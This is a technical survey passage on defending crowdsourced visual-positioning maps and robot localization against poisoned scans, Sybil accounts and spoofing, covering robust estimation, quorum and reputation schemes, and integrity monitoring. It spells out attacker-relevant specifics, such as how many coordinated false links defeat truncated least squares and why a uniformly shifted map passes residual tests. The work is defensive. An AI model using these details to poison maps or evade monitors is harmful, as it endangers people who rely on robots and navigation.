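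The best evidence for holding data apart comes from simulated drones. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), teams of drones shared their maps while exploring buildings, forests and tunnels. One compromised drone invented extra teammates that sent false scans. In the simplest defence, each drone compared the data it received with what it later saw, and deleted everything from a sender once it was 99% sure that more than 2% of that sender's data was wrong. Against the more careful attackers, this still left 3,000 to 4,800 false cells, each 20 centimetres wide, in a typical honest drone's map.

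Quarantining data from new teammates helped most. Drones stored a new teammate's data but didn't use it until they saw the teammate itself, or until two drones they had already seen reported seeing it. With the quarantine, about 60 false cells remained, as many as in a team with no attacker. When there was no attack, the quarantine increased the time needed to explore 90% of a map from 134 to 155 seconds. A street scan might have to wait months to be confirmed.

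### Checking the claimed location

Niantic's *Location verification through visual positioning* (2024), a patent application, describes a server that computes possible poses from a phone's images and compares them with the pose the phone reports. If all of them are too far from the reported pose, the server treats the data as probably faked and can close the account. The application doesn't show that Niantic has deployed the method, which is aimed at players who fake their location rather than people who upload scans. The same comparison would have caught the swapped sequences on Mapillary if a trusted map had already covered both places.

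The application also makes it harder to fool the server with a few images prepared in advance. A phone might store an image every tenth of a second for 30 seconds and report its path. The server then requests images from randomly chosen moments, or from a suspicious stretch such as an unusually straight line, so a forger would need a matching image for each of 300 moments. The server can also detect an image sent twice, and compare a phone's air pressure and Wi-Fi readings with those of phones supposedly nearby. An old scan with a false date might fail the Wi-Fi comparison, because some of the networks it lists would have disappeared.

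The limit on the allowed difference is hard to choose, because a limit loose enough to accept genuine scans near tall buildings, which disturb GPS, also lets small shifts through. If a scan matches a trusted map, the operator can use its images to place it to within centimetres without the claimed coordinates, so a 20-metre error in the GPS tags does no harm. Small shifts are therefore most dangerous where no trusted map exists.

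Small errors can also accumulate if the merging software checks each new scan against scans it has already accepted. Suppose it tolerates an error of 10 centimetres and uses the newest scan as its reference. Twenty scans, each shifted 10 centimetres east of the one before, could then move the map by 2 metres without any of them exceeding the tolerance. Comparing every scan with the same fixed set of trusted images would prevent this.

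A mismatch may also mean that the map is wrong. If a false scan has already entered the map, the next honest contributor will fail the check, and closing that person's account would remove the best source of evidence against the false scan. The operator should check both the new scan and the map before punishing anyone.

### Testing the map with scans kept out of it

Niantic's *Simulated consistency check for points of interest on three-dimensional maps* (2024), another patent application, describes using perhaps 80% of incoming scans to build maps and the other 20% to test them. The software picks pairs of frames from a test scan that show different parts of the scene, or that face at least 60 degrees apart, so that the same error is unlikely to affect both. The map gives a position for each frame, p₁ and p₂, and the phone's sensors give the displacement d between them. If the map is accurate,

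p₂ − p₁ ≈ d

The standard is loose enough that a test scan can succeed if the map locates a tenth of the scan's frames and virtual objects would appear, on average, within 200 pixels of the right spot on a 1080-pixel display. That suits the stated purpose of sending players to places where augmented reality will work.

This test, like the fit to GPS coordinates described earlier, can detect a bent or stretched map but not one that has shifted as a whole, because the shift cancels out of p₂ − p₁. The operator should divide the scans by contributor, so that it never uses the same person's scans both to build a map and to test it.

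The same comparison can test a new scan against a trusted map. A video spliced from two streets should fail, because the jump between them would not match the movement the phone recorded.

### Merging scans when some links are false

To merge a scan into the map, software looks for links, which are pairs of frames that seem to show the same surface. Each link implies a position for the new scan relative to the map. Look-alike buildings produce false links, so the software needs a way to choose which links to use.

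One popular method is pairwise consistency maximization. As *Towards Collaborative Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2021) explains, it searches for the largest set of links in which every pair agrees. If five links put a scan in one spot and three others put it in three different spots, the method keeps the five. But if an attacker adds six links that all put the scan 20 metres farther east, the method keeps those six instead.

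Other methods keep every link but reduce the influence of doubtful ones. Switchable constraints give each link a weight between 0 and 1, which the optimiser adjusts along with the positions. A penalty for lowering the weights stops it from simply discarding all the evidence. Truncated least squares has a similar effect by limiting how much any one link can cost. For the position x of a single scan, it minimizes

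E(x) = Σ min(‖zᵢ − x‖², c²)

Here zᵢ is the position implied by link i, and c is the error beyond which the software treats a link as wrong. *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (Carlone, 2022) analyses a more general form of this objective.

How many coordinated false links can it bear? Suppose h honest links scatter around the true position with a mean squared error of σ², while m false links agree exactly on a distant one. The true position costs about hσ² + mc², and the false position costs hc². The false position wins if

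m > h(1 − σ²/c²)

With 100 honest links, a typical error of 30 centimetres and c set to 1 metre, the limit is 91 false links. An attacker therefore needs 92, slightly fewer than the number of honest links, because the attacker can invent measurements that agree perfectly, without the errors found in real ones.

The optimiser also has to find the lowest value of E, and it can get stuck at a poor solution if it starts in the wrong place. Yang, Antonante and colleagues (2019), in *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception*, avoid the need for a good starting guess. Their method begins with a smoother problem that has a single minimum and gradually turns it into the real one. In one version, which uses a smooth cost instead of a sharp cap, each link has the weight

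wᵢ = (μc² / (rᵢ² + μc²))²

where rᵢ is the link's current error. The control value μ starts high and falls by a factor of 1.4 in each round until it reaches about 1. If c is 1 metre and the largest error is 20 metres, μ starts at 800. The worst link then has a weight of 0.44, and a link with an error of half a metre has a weight of almost 1. If the errors stayed the same, about twenty rounds later the worst link's weight would be 0.000006 and the other's 0.64. The software thus has time to settle near a good solution before it rejects anything completely.

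Yang and colleagues tested the method on two standard sets of robot routes with added false loop closures. On one set, the errors remained acceptable until 70 to 80% of the closures were false. On the other, the version based on truncated least squares withstood 90% false closures. These figures are consistent with the limit of about half because the false closures were random and rarely agreed with one another. They also left the robot's own record of its movement intact.

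Carlone notes that once coordinated errors are the majority, they can all be consistent with any one wrong answer, so the estimate can be arbitrarily far from the truth. *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026), a study of misleading data from rovers, also finds that pairwise consistency and graduated non-convexity are very effective against look-alike places but insufficient against agents that deliberately mislead.

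An operator can make a false majority harder to obtain by counting contributors instead of links, because a single 300-frame scan might supply hundreds of links that share one error. Lajoie and colleagues used a related idea in their model of look-alike places, which represents the correlation between false links instead of treating them as independent. A mapping service could go further and combine all the links from one contributor into a single link.

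Trusted measurements also help if the software doesn't cap how much they can add to E. Suppose a surveyor's measurement puts the scan at its true position, and the software adds the squared distance from that point to E. With c still at 1 metre, moving the scan 20 metres then takes about 400 more false links, but moving it 2 metres takes only about four more. Giving the survey a hundred times the weight of an ordinary link raises the 2-metre figure to over 300, so accurate surveys should have much more weight than ordinary scans.

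Carlone also studies methods that return a short list of possible answers, at least one of which should be close to the truth. Such methods would suit a mapping service. If 55 links supported one position and 45 supported another 20 metres away, the software could report both positions and leave the scan unmerged until someone checked the place.

### Rejecting unrelated pictures

Networks such as VGGT, which reconstruct a scene in one pass, have no separate step for discarding bad links. In *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*, Han, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that VGGT's internal features still distinguish related images from unrelated ones. Their method uses features from the network's last layer to compare one chosen image with each of the others, drops those whose similarity is below a fixed threshold, and runs the network again on the rest.

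The researchers mixed 30 pictures of a landmark with 50 pictures of other scenes. Filtering reduced the error in the estimated camera positions by about 30%. Across four image collections, this version of the method rejected between 59% and 98% of the unrelated pictures on average.

The unrelated pictures were random, not chosen to deceive. A scan of the right street with shifted coordinates would pass, because its pictures do belong with the others. If the first image came from an attacker, the filter might keep the false pictures and discard the genuine ones, so the operator should start from a trusted image. The images that Song and colleagues altered to mislead VGGT disrupted its internal features, so a similar attack might defeat the filter even with a trusted first image.

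### How many contributors must agree

A quorum rule accepts a change only when a set number of contributors support it. If 5% of accounts are malicious and the operator draws three at random, the probability that all three are malicious is 0.05³, or 0.0125% (one in 8,000). With one draw for each of a million places, about 125 draws would contain only malicious accounts, although the three accounts would also have to submit the same false change.

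Letting two out of three accounts decide is much weaker, because at least two are malicious in 0.725% of draws, 58 times as often as all three are. But requiring all three to agree lets a single malicious account block a genuine update, and at least one is malicious in 14% of draws. When the vote is split, the operator could draw more accounts instead of rejecting the change.

These figures depend on a random draw, which an open map doesn't normally have because contributors choose where to scan. At a back entrance that nobody else visits, one attacker with three accounts can supply all three scans, so the 5% figure for the whole service is irrelevant there. The attacker can do the same at a busy place by getting there first, if the operator accepts the first three scans that agree.

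The operator could restore some randomness by choosing nearby contributors and asking them to scan a particular doorway. The attacker would then need many accounts in that area, not just three. This should work in a city centre, but on a quiet road there may be nobody to ask.

The accounts that confirm a scan also need independent owners. In the drone simulations, the quarantine required two witnesses, but two compromised drones still got a median of 1,386 false cells past it. Mahesh and colleagues think each attacker probably vouched for the other's imaginary teammates. A mapping service should be suspicious when the same few accounts keep confirming one another and nobody else confirms them.

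### How patient attackers earn trust

Weighting contributors by reputation can make new Sybil accounts less useful. Suppose a change needs a combined weight of 2, an established account has a weight of 0.9, and a new one has 0.1. Three established contributors can then approve the change, while an attacker using new accounts needs twenty of them.

A short record is weak evidence, however. If an operator starts with no idea how often an account sends bad scans, and then sees n good scans and no bad ones, the probability that more than a share r of the account's scans are bad is

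P = (1 − r)ⁿ⁺¹

This comes from the statistical model that the drones used to judge one another. With r at 2%, P is still 80% after ten good scans and falls below 1% only after 227. Few volunteers will scan that many places. The drones could decide quickly because they checked thousands of cells, but a street scan with false coordinates is wrong as a whole, so checking thousands of its points is not equivalent to checking thousands of scans.

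Patient attackers can also build a good record by submitting accurate scans. If an account needs 20 confirmed scans before its scans get full weight, three accounts need 60, which takes five hours at five minutes per scan. The operator gets 60 useful scans, but the attacker can then falsify one place, which may be worth the effort for someone with a particular target.

*Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) shows a similar problem among robots that train a shared model. Robots earned tokens for good contributions and needed tokens to take part. Malicious robots first earned tokens honestly, then used them to manipulate the model. When there were three or more malicious robots, they consistently gained more tokens than the honest group.

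Trust can make an attack worse. Some of the imaginary drones passed on mostly real map data and stayed out of sight of honest drones' cameras. In office buildings, 935 false cells remained when drones only checked the data. When drones could also learn to trust one another, the number rose to 2,168, most likely because the fake drones gained trust and then confirmed one another's false data. It fell to 206 when drones checked walls separately and trusted only teammates whose bodies they had seen.

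Limiting newcomers gives the operator time to find bad accounts. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), new robots can't at first vote on whether to remove others. The scheme works as long as robots don't join faster than the swarm can remove the malicious ones. A mapping service could similarly limit how many new accounts may confirm changes in one district each week. It could also avoid settling a dispute about a loading bay in one town based on trust that an account earned by scanning statues in another.

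### When the street really has changed

A genuine scan of a rebuilt shopfront conflicts with the old map, and so does a scan with a false shopfront edited into it. If the operator rejects every scan that conflicts with the map, the map goes out of date, but always accepting the newest scan lets anyone change the map by submitting a fake one.

Software can narrow down why a scan disagrees with the map by checking which parts don't match. It can use the camera's pose to predict which map points should be visible. If 70% appear where expected and the missing ones all lie on one building, the scan probably shows the right street, with that building changed or blocked from view. Clear views from several angles can rule out an obstruction such as a parked van. If every point fits but the coordinates are 30 metres off, the location data is probably wrong. If nothing fits, the scan probably shows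 somewhere else. These checks can't distinguish a real renovation from a careful edit, so the new part still needs confirmation.

A report from a second contributor can greatly increase confidence that a change is real. Suppose a façade has a 1% chance of changing in a given month. Honest contributors report a real change 90% of the time, and report a change that hasn't happened 2% of the time because of poor light or a van blocking the view. One contributor in a hundred is an attacker who always reports a change. A report of a change is then about 30 times as likely if the façade has changed as if it hasn't. One such report raises the chance that the change is real from 1% to 23%. A second report from an unrelated contributor raises it to 90%, and a third to 99.6%. A second scan from the same attacker should leave it at 23%.

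Until a dispute is resolved, the service can stop using the disputed points for precise positions without deleting them. Users whose cameras can see enough of the rest of the street would notice little difference, while others would get a coarser position or none. But an attacker could then disable positioning at a place by disputing it repeatedly, much as false reports could get entries deleted at some Wi-Fi positioning providers. The operator therefore has to settle disputes quickly, starting with the places where robots depend on the map.

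When a new scan conflicts with the map or with other contributors' scans, a trusted resurvey can settle the matter: an employee or other trusted person scans the place again. Li and colleagues built their indoor Wi-Fi system around this idea. In each update, the server first adds the walks recorded by trusted people and checks whether the average or spread of any signal has changed significantly. If none has, it accepts no data from unknown contributors. If one has, it uses the trusted walks to choose among the unknown ones. It judges each walk without regard to the contributor's history, so an attacker gains nothing by first building a good record.

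However, the map can't change until a trusted person visits. In a city, a service could instead use public scans to find possible changes and send trusted people only to those places. Suppose the service covers 10,000 places, public scans show possible changes at 1% of them each month, and one person can scan 50 places a day. Checking those changes would take two days a month, whereas resurveying everything would take 200 days.

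A few random visits are worth adding, because an attacker may falsify a place that nobody disputes. If the operator resurveys 2% of its places each month, it has only a 22% chance of visiting any one false place within a year. But if an attacker has falsified ten places, the operator has a 91% chance of visiting at least one in that time, and finding one fake gives it a reason to examine everything else from the same accounts.

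Expiry dates deal with changes that nobody reports. A map point could lose weight with time since its last confirmation, quickly for a poster and very slowly for a stone arch. But if the weight halves every six months and somebody scans a quiet street only once a year, the old map has a quarter of its original weight when the next scan arrives, and a false scan would count for four times as much as the true one. When a map expires, the service should therefore report less confidence and request a trusted scan, without making the map easier for a stranger to replace.

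### Places with no earlier map

The operator has nothing to localize a new scan against if nobody has scanned the place before. Searching the rest of the map for the same scene would catch swapped coordinates if one of the two places is already on the map, but it would not catch an invented street or a genuine scan shifted by a few metres.

The software can check the position of such a scan by comparing the scanned walls with building outlines from aerial and satellite data, which a street-level contributor can't change. If the aerial data places walls to within about 1.5 metres, a 5-metre shift should stand out, but a 2-metre shift could be an ordinary error. The method also fails indoors and beneath dense trees.

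Trusted vehicles can do better at street level if they don't use the disputed map to locate themselves. If a delivery robot locates itself with a map that is 2 metres wrong and tags its images with those positions, the images will appear to confirm the error. The robot should also send its raw GPS and wheel readings so that the operator can calculate its route without the map. Averaging many trips would reduce random GPS errors, but reflections from the same tall building may shift the GPS positions in the same direction on every trip.

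Niantic Spatial does nearly the opposite, using players' scans as the reference for poorer data elsewhere, as Fortune reported. This makes sense for places with hundreds of scans, where many people have in effect checked one another's work. Treating a lone scan of an alley as equally reliable just because its images are sharp would be risky.

The operator could show the new map only to its contributor, or use it for games but not for robots, until a second person or a trusted vehicle confirms such a scan. A false scan of the alley might then put a game character in the wrong doorway, but it wouldn't send a delivery robot there.

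## Monitoring position estimates while a robot or vehicle is moving

Upload checks will miss some false scans, and nobody inspects a street for moved landmarks before a robot drives down it. A machine that steers by its estimated position therefore needs to notice within seconds that the estimate may be wrong. Integrity monitoring means checking, while a system runs, whether its position estimate can be trusted, and warning in time if it can't. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to satellite navigation in aviation, where engineers have used it for decades. Mobile networks have since adopted a version for their own positioning services.

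### Four quantities from aviation

The alert limit is the largest position error an application can safely tolerate. For a delivery robot half a metre from the kerb, it might be 0.5 metres. The protection level is a computed bound that the position error should exceed only with a stated, very small probability. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning. Engineers set a target for it by listing the possible accidents and their likelihood. The time to alert is the longest acceptable delay between an error becoming dangerous and the warning.

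A machine can't measure its own position error without knowing its true position, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is higher, the system declares its position unavailable, even though the actual error may be tiny. The dangerous case is when the protection level is below the alert limit but the true error is above that limit. Aviation engineers call this hazardous misleading information.

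Small probabilities add up quickly. A robot that estimates its position ten times a second for eight hours makes 288,000 estimates a day. If each estimate has a 1 in 10 million chance of a dangerous error without a warning, and errors are independent, the robot has about a 3% chance of at least one such error per day. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would average about 29 a day. Real errors tend to last for many images in a row, so there would be fewer separate incidents, but longer ones. An operator therefore has to state whether a risk target applies to one estimate, one hour or one trip.

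### Testing whether the measurements agree

Satellite receivers use receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) to check whether redundant measurements agree. Suppose a robot on a straight street takes four measurements of its position along the street, one from each of four landmarks, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.20 metres. The least-squares estimate is the average of the four, with a standard error of 0.20/√4 = 0.10 metres.

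For a full pose, the same calculation uses matrices. Near the current estimate, the measurements approximately satisfy

z = Hx + v + f

Here z contains the measurements, each divided by its standard error, and x is the unknown position or pose. H describes how much each measurement changes when x changes, v is ordinary noise, and f contains any faults. The least-squares estimate is x̂ = H⁺z, where H⁺ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ. Subtracting the measurements that this estimate predicts leaves the residual:

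r = z − Hx̂ = (I − HH⁺)(v + f)

The true position x cancels out, so the machine can compute r without knowing where it is. If there are no faults and the noise is Gaussian, the sum of the squared residuals follows a chi-squared distribution with n − m degrees of freedom, where n is the number of measurements and m the number of unknowns. The four landmarks and one unknown give three degrees of freedom. Noise alone pushes the sum above 16.3 about once in 1,000 estimates, so 16.3 is a reasonable alarm threshold.

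Suppose the position estimates from four landmarks are 10.1, 9.9, 10.2 and 11.8 metres. Their average is 10.5 metres, and the differences from it are −0.4, −0.6, −0.3 and 1.3 metres. Dividing each difference by 0.20, squaring the results and adding them gives 57.5, well above the threshold.

### Bounding the error that the test can miss

Consider ordinary noise alone first. With a standard error σ of 0.10 metres and an allowed risk of 1 in 10 million, a Gaussian model gives

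protection level = kσ = 5.33 × 0.10 ≈ 0.53 metres

This bound exceeds an alert limit of 0.5 metres, so the robot would have to treat its position as unavailable, although its typical error is only 10 centimetres. Reducing the standard error to just under 9.4 centimetres would bring the bound below the limit.

The bound must also cover faults too small to trigger the test. If one of the four landmarks is wrong by b metres, the average moves by b/4. The fault also adds a component of length λ = √(3/4) × b/0.20 to the residual. Dividing the position error, b/4, by λ gives a slope of about 0.058 metres. A steep slope means a fault can move the estimate a long way while changing the residual only slightly.

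Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, apply this reasoning to all six numbers of a camera's pose. They calculate the slope g for the worst possible fault in each set of image points that might fail, take the largest, and combine it with the noise:

protection level = g_max × λ̄ + kσ

Here λ̄ is the fault size, measured in the residual, at which the test's probability of missing the fault equals the maximum the risk budget allows. In the street example, suppose one of the four landmarks is faulty in 1 estimate in 20,000, and the total risk is split equally between faults and noise. The budget then allows the test to miss 1 fault in 1,000, which makes λ̄ about 6.9. The fault term is 0.40 metres, the noise term rises slightly to 0.55, and the protection level is about 0.95 metres.

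More landmarks make monitoring easier even when they don't improve accuracy. If 100 rougher landmarks gave the same standard error of 0.10 metres, the fault term for a single bad landmark would fall to roughly 0.1 metres. A camera that sees hundreds of window corners should therefore be easier to monitor than a receiver that sees eight satellites, provided that the corners fail separately.

### Why a poisoned map passes the test

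If a false scan supplied all four landmarks and put them 2 metres too far east, every measurement would be wrong by the same amount, and so would the average. The differences between the measurements wouldn't change, so the test would still pass just as easily, and the computed protection level would still be 0.95 metres.

This fault has the form f = Hc, where c is the shift. Since (I − HH⁺)H = 0, the fault leaves the residual unchanged but moves the estimate by exactly c. Bruvik and colleagues point out that a valid error bound would be infinite if faults could take any form. RAIM gives a finite bound only because engineers limit the faults it has to cover.

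Bruvik and colleagues assume that image points fail independently. At the earlier fault rate, each landmark fails in 1 estimate in 80,000, so all four would fail together in about 2 of every 10²⁰ estimates. This risk is negligible for window corners misread by chance. But if one contributor supplied all four landmarks, they are as likely to fail together as that contributor is to send a false scan.

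A partly poisoned map can pass the residual test if RANSAC runs first, as it usually does in visual systems. Without RANSAC, if two of the four landmarks are 2 metres off, the squared residuals add up to about 100 and the alarm goes off. With RANSAC, if most of the matches agree on the false position, the others are discarded before the residual test, and the remaining matches show no disagreement.

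One fix would be to add to the list of faults the possibility that everything from one contributor is wrong. The software would compute the pose with and without that contributor's points, and raise an alarm if the two poses differ by more than noise can explain. Satellite navigation engineers use a similar method, called solution separation, which leaves out one satellite at a time. For a VPS, the map would have to record who supplied each point, and enough points from other people would have to be in view, so the method wouldn't work in an alley that only one person has scanned.

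### Visual monitors from 2019 to 2024

*Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (Li and Waslander, 2019) shows how much a bound on position error depends on the map. This early visual method computed such bounds, called protection levels, for a drone with a stereo camera and a map built beforehand. It repeatedly removed the match that contributed most to the squared residuals until the rest passed the test. If too few matches remained, it declared the position unsafe.

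They tested it on recordings of five drone flights through a machine hall, where a laser tracker had measured the drone's true position. The usual bound of three standard deviations should contain 99.7% of errors, but under the default assumption about image noise, it contained only 22% to 54% of the errors along one axis. The protection level contained about 95% on four flights and 85% on the fifth. Assuming more noise raised those last two figures to nearly 100% and about 95%.

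Li and Waslander suspected that errors in the map caused the poor result on the fifth flight. They built another map with the SLAM software and measured the drone's error relative to that map's positions, so that errors in the map no longer counted. The typical error fell from 3.2 to 1.1 centimetres, and the bound worked much better. Map errors of a few centimetres had been enough to spoil the bound, even though nobody had tampered with the map. Li and Waslander left map uncertainty to future work.

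*Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (Gupta and Gao, 2021) covers a case where no simple equation links the image to the position. A neural network compares a car's camera image with a view of a 3D map made by lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The network estimates the position error from 24 slightly different starting points, and the protection level grows if the estimates disagree.

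They set the integrity risk at 1%, which is 100,000 times the risk in the street example. The error exceeded the bound in about 1% of cases, compared with 5% sideways and lengthways when they relied on the network's own uncertainty. Stricter targets either failed to reduce the rate or made the bounds much looser and increased false alarms, which the researchers acknowledge were already the main weakness. A map shifted as a whole would presumably defeat this method too, because all 24 answers would give the same wrong place.

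Place recognition needs a different kind of monitor because its errors can jump from a few centimetres to the length of a building. *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* (Claxton, Malone and colleagues, 2024) describes a small neural network trained to predict whether each match was close enough to use. Its inputs were 192 statistics, such as how the best match's similarity compared with those of the other stored images.

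On a real wheeled robot, indoors and outdoors, the monitor raised the share of trips that ended within half a metre of the goal from 41% to 55%. The average error at the goal fell from 9.8 to 3.1 metres. But the largest errors stayed at about 50 metres, because accepting a single false match could still make the robot stop far too early.

The researchers also had the software look back over the last 1.5 metres of travel, take the best match the monitor had accepted, and add the distance measured by the wheels since then. If the monitor had accepted none, the software gave no position. This reduced the average error on a repeated route from about 2.0 to 0.5 metres. The monitor learned from ordinary failures such as glare and changed lighting. A stored image with false coordinates would look like an excellent match, so the monitor would have no basis for rejecting it.

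### Aircraft landing and conformal bounds

Much of the recent work concerns aircraft that find a runway by camera. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz et al., 2025) describes a network trained to locate the corners of a runway and estimate its uncertainty about each one. A network can report low uncertainty and still be badly wrong on images unlike its training data, so the system also runs a residual test, which rejects the four corners if they don't fit the known shape of the runway.

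Bruvik and colleagues extended this work from detecting faults to computing protection levels. Four corners give eight image coordinates for the six unknowns of a pose, so the test can handle only one bad corner at a time. Handling more faults at once requires more points, such as runway markings. The fault probabilities are assumptions, because satellite operators have long records of how often satellites fail but nobody has comparable records for a network's mistakes.

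A runway is an easier case than a street in one respect, because its corners have surveyed coordinates that the public can't change on the map.

Conformal prediction bounds the position error without assuming that errors are Gaussian. Engineers run the system on n cases where they know the true position and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For an allowed risk α, the bound is the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 cases and a risk of 1%, this is the 990th error. The error in a new case then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the bound, as long as the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones.

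*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes that a detector draws around runways. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) applies the same method to the estimated distance between a receiving aircraft's fuel probe and the basket trailing behind a tanker. The docking software uses the resulting bound as a safety margin.

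For a risk of 1 in 10 million, the formula requires at least 9,999,999 test cases. A camera taking ten images a second would produce that many in less than 12 days, but neighbouring images show almost the same scene and so don't count as separate cases. The requirement that conditions match between calibration and use is a bigger problem here. If someone poisons the map after the engineers have calibrated the bound, the old errors are a poor guide to the new ones. Recalibrating on the poisoned map won't help if the "true" positions come from that map.

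### Malone's tests with simulated detectors

Malone and colleagues asked how good an attack detector would have to be to help a robot that relies on place recognition. They used four ways of corrupting the numerical summary of a camera image:

- setting part of it to a single random value
- filling part of it with random values
- copying values from an earlier camera image
- copying values from a random image stored in the map

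Each version could affect either scattered values or one solid block, for a total of eight attacks. The researchers changed the summaries directly and put nothing in front of a camera.

Random and constant values did little damage, because a random change to a summary with so many numbers rarely makes it resemble any particular place. Values from earlier camera images did only slightly more. Values copied from the stored map did the most damage, because they made the current view resemble a real but wrong location. The effect was especially strong in an office, where the corridors already looked alike. Scattered changes had similar effects to changes made in blocks, and errors rose sharply once an attack altered about half of the summary.

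The main experiment used recorded routes through the office and a university campus. The robot could travel fast or slowly. In each zone, the probability of an attack was 10% at one speed and 70% at the other, but the robot wasn't told which speed was safer. Whenever the detector reported an attack, the robot ignored the position estimate for that image. After ten reports, it tried each speed for ten images and continued at the one with fewer reports.

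The researchers simulated the detector with software that reported attacks at random, at chosen rates of true and false detections. They repeated the experiment 100 times for each route. The table gives errors along the route, in metres, for three place recognition programs.

| Route and program | Average, no detector | Average, 75% true and 25% false detections | Average, 95% true and 5% false | Maximum, no detector | Maximum, 95% true and 5% false |
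|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, AP-GeM | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| Office, NetVLAD | 1.35 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 35.5 | 34.2 |
| Office, SALAD | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 35.3 | 32.5 |
| Campus, AP-GeM | 1.03 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Campus, NetVLAD | 1.44 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Campus, SALAD | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 80.8 | 78.6 |

With 75% true and 25% false detections, the average error fell by between 42% and 60%. A detector no better than chance gave no consistent improvement. The median error was 10 to 20 centimetres throughout and hardly changed, because most estimates were already good. The maximum error hardly changed either. These results don't amount to a protection level, because rare errors large enough to put a robot in the road can remain even when the average falls.

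The researchers also counted a robot as lost if attacks affected more than half of its images. By that standard, robots without a detector completed roughly 75% to 95% of their trips, and robots with one completed them all. When the threshold was lowered to a third of the images, robots without a detector completed between 10% and 20% of their trips, while those with a detector whose true detection rate was above 60% typically still completed every trip.

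The design favoured the detectors in two ways. Attacks were very common, whereas on an ordinary street they would be so rare that nearly all alarms would be false, as with uploads. At ten images a second, a 25% false-alarm rate means 2.5 false alarms every second. The simulated detector's mistakes were also independent from one image to the next, so a few more images corrected them. A real detector that misses a poster once will probably keep missing it while it is in view.

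If the detector's mistakes really were independent, counting flagged images would solve the false alarm problem. A robot that reacted only when the detector flagged at least 8 of 10 images would react to 53% of ten-image attacks but to 0.04% of harmless ten-image stretches, or about one false alarm every 40 minutes.

In a separate test, Malone and colleagues subtly altered 3,876 street images to mislead the recognition program MixVPR. Its share of correct matches fell from 86% to 25%. The same images had less effect on two other programs, reducing SALAD's share from 85% to 68% and AP-GeM's from 71% to 60%. A second program could therefore partially check the first, although both would be wrong if they used the same poisoned map.

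### Comparing the camera with other sensors

Another sensor can expose an error that leaves no trace in the images. The usual test raises an alarm if two position estimates, p₁ and p₂, differ by more than their combined uncertainty allows:

|p₁ − p₂| > k√(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If the camera's position estimate has a standard error of 0.10 metres, GPS has one of 3 metres and k is 3, the two estimates have to differ by about 9 metres to raise an alarm. This check would detect a photograph of another district but not a map that is 2 metres off.

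Wheel sensors measure distance travelled, so they catch sudden jumps in the visual position estimate. A delivery robot at five miles per hour moves 22 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If it enters a stretch of map that is shifted 2 metres forward, the visual estimate jumps by 2.22 metres while the wheel sensors measure only 0.22. Inside the stretch the two agree again, so the robot can detect the shift only as it enters, and not at all if it starts its trip there. If the shift instead builds up gradually over 100 metres, the disagreement is 2%, which could easily come from a worn tyre. Wheel sensors are most useful when the robot is standing still. In the attack that Xu and colleagues imagined on a vehicle at a red light, they would show no movement while the visual estimate drifted.

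A drone can check its visual position estimates against its accelerometer and gyroscope instead of wheel sensors. Over 30 seconds, a constant accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared would make the calculated position wrong by about 22 metres. That is poor for navigation but more than accurate enough to detect the 252-metre shift that Ebine and colleagues produced with moving patterns. It couldn't detect a drift of a few metres over the same time.

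Lidar supplies its own light and measures shape, so a printed façade or a projected tree appears flat in its scans. The robot or vehicle can also compare the lidar's measured distance to a wall with the distance on the map. But if the operator aligned the lidar map with the poisoned visual map, both maps contain the same shift, and both sensors will give the same wrong position.

Comparing two position estimates is a weaker check when they share data. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) describes a monitor that compares two position solutions computed from the same satellite measurements. Because of this overlap, the design uses disagreement as a warning about the software's health and doesn't count agreement towards the safety bound. An aircraft could have a more independent check, since *From Keypoints to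 Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes computing position from runway corners and feeding it into a sensor-fusion filter as an independent measurement. A VPS that uses GPS to choose which map to search provides a weaker check on GPS.

Attackers can also target several sources at once. Liu and Papadimitratos found that phones displayed no warning when they lost GPS and relied entirely on Wi-Fi signals, including false ones. When satellite and network positions disagreed, the phones generally used the satellite position because it seemed more precise, even when it was false. Requiring GPS and Wi-Fi to agree would not have stopped the researchers' coordinated attack, which falsified both.

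One defence against spoofing compares positions calculated from many subsets of the signals. It was tested on 68 drives during authorised satellite-spoofing trials in Norway, and on a laboratory simulation of a coordinated attack along three walking routes. At false-alarm rates of 5% to 10%, its detection rates were 18% to 24% higher than those of simpler methods on the drives, and up to 58% higher in the simulation. It detected attacks in about four seconds on average.

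These results are encouraging for phones but not good enough for a robot on a pavement. The researchers counted a position as spoofed only if it was more than 30 metres wrong, and a robot at five miles per hour covers 9 metres in four seconds. However, they had trouble taking over a phone's satellite position without first jamming the real signals. A robot should therefore treat a GPS position that returns after a sudden outage as suspect, at least until wheel or camera measurements confirm it.

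### What the machine does on an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the machine has a safe response ready. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a proposal for positioning vehicles in road tunnels, defines three states. In the nominal state, the bound on position error is within the alert limit and the checks pass. In the degraded state, the bound is too large or the sensors provide too little information. In the fallback state, the bound is invalid, for example because the timing data is wrong. The proposal also warns against calling a number a protection level before tests have measured how often it fails and how quickly the warning comes.

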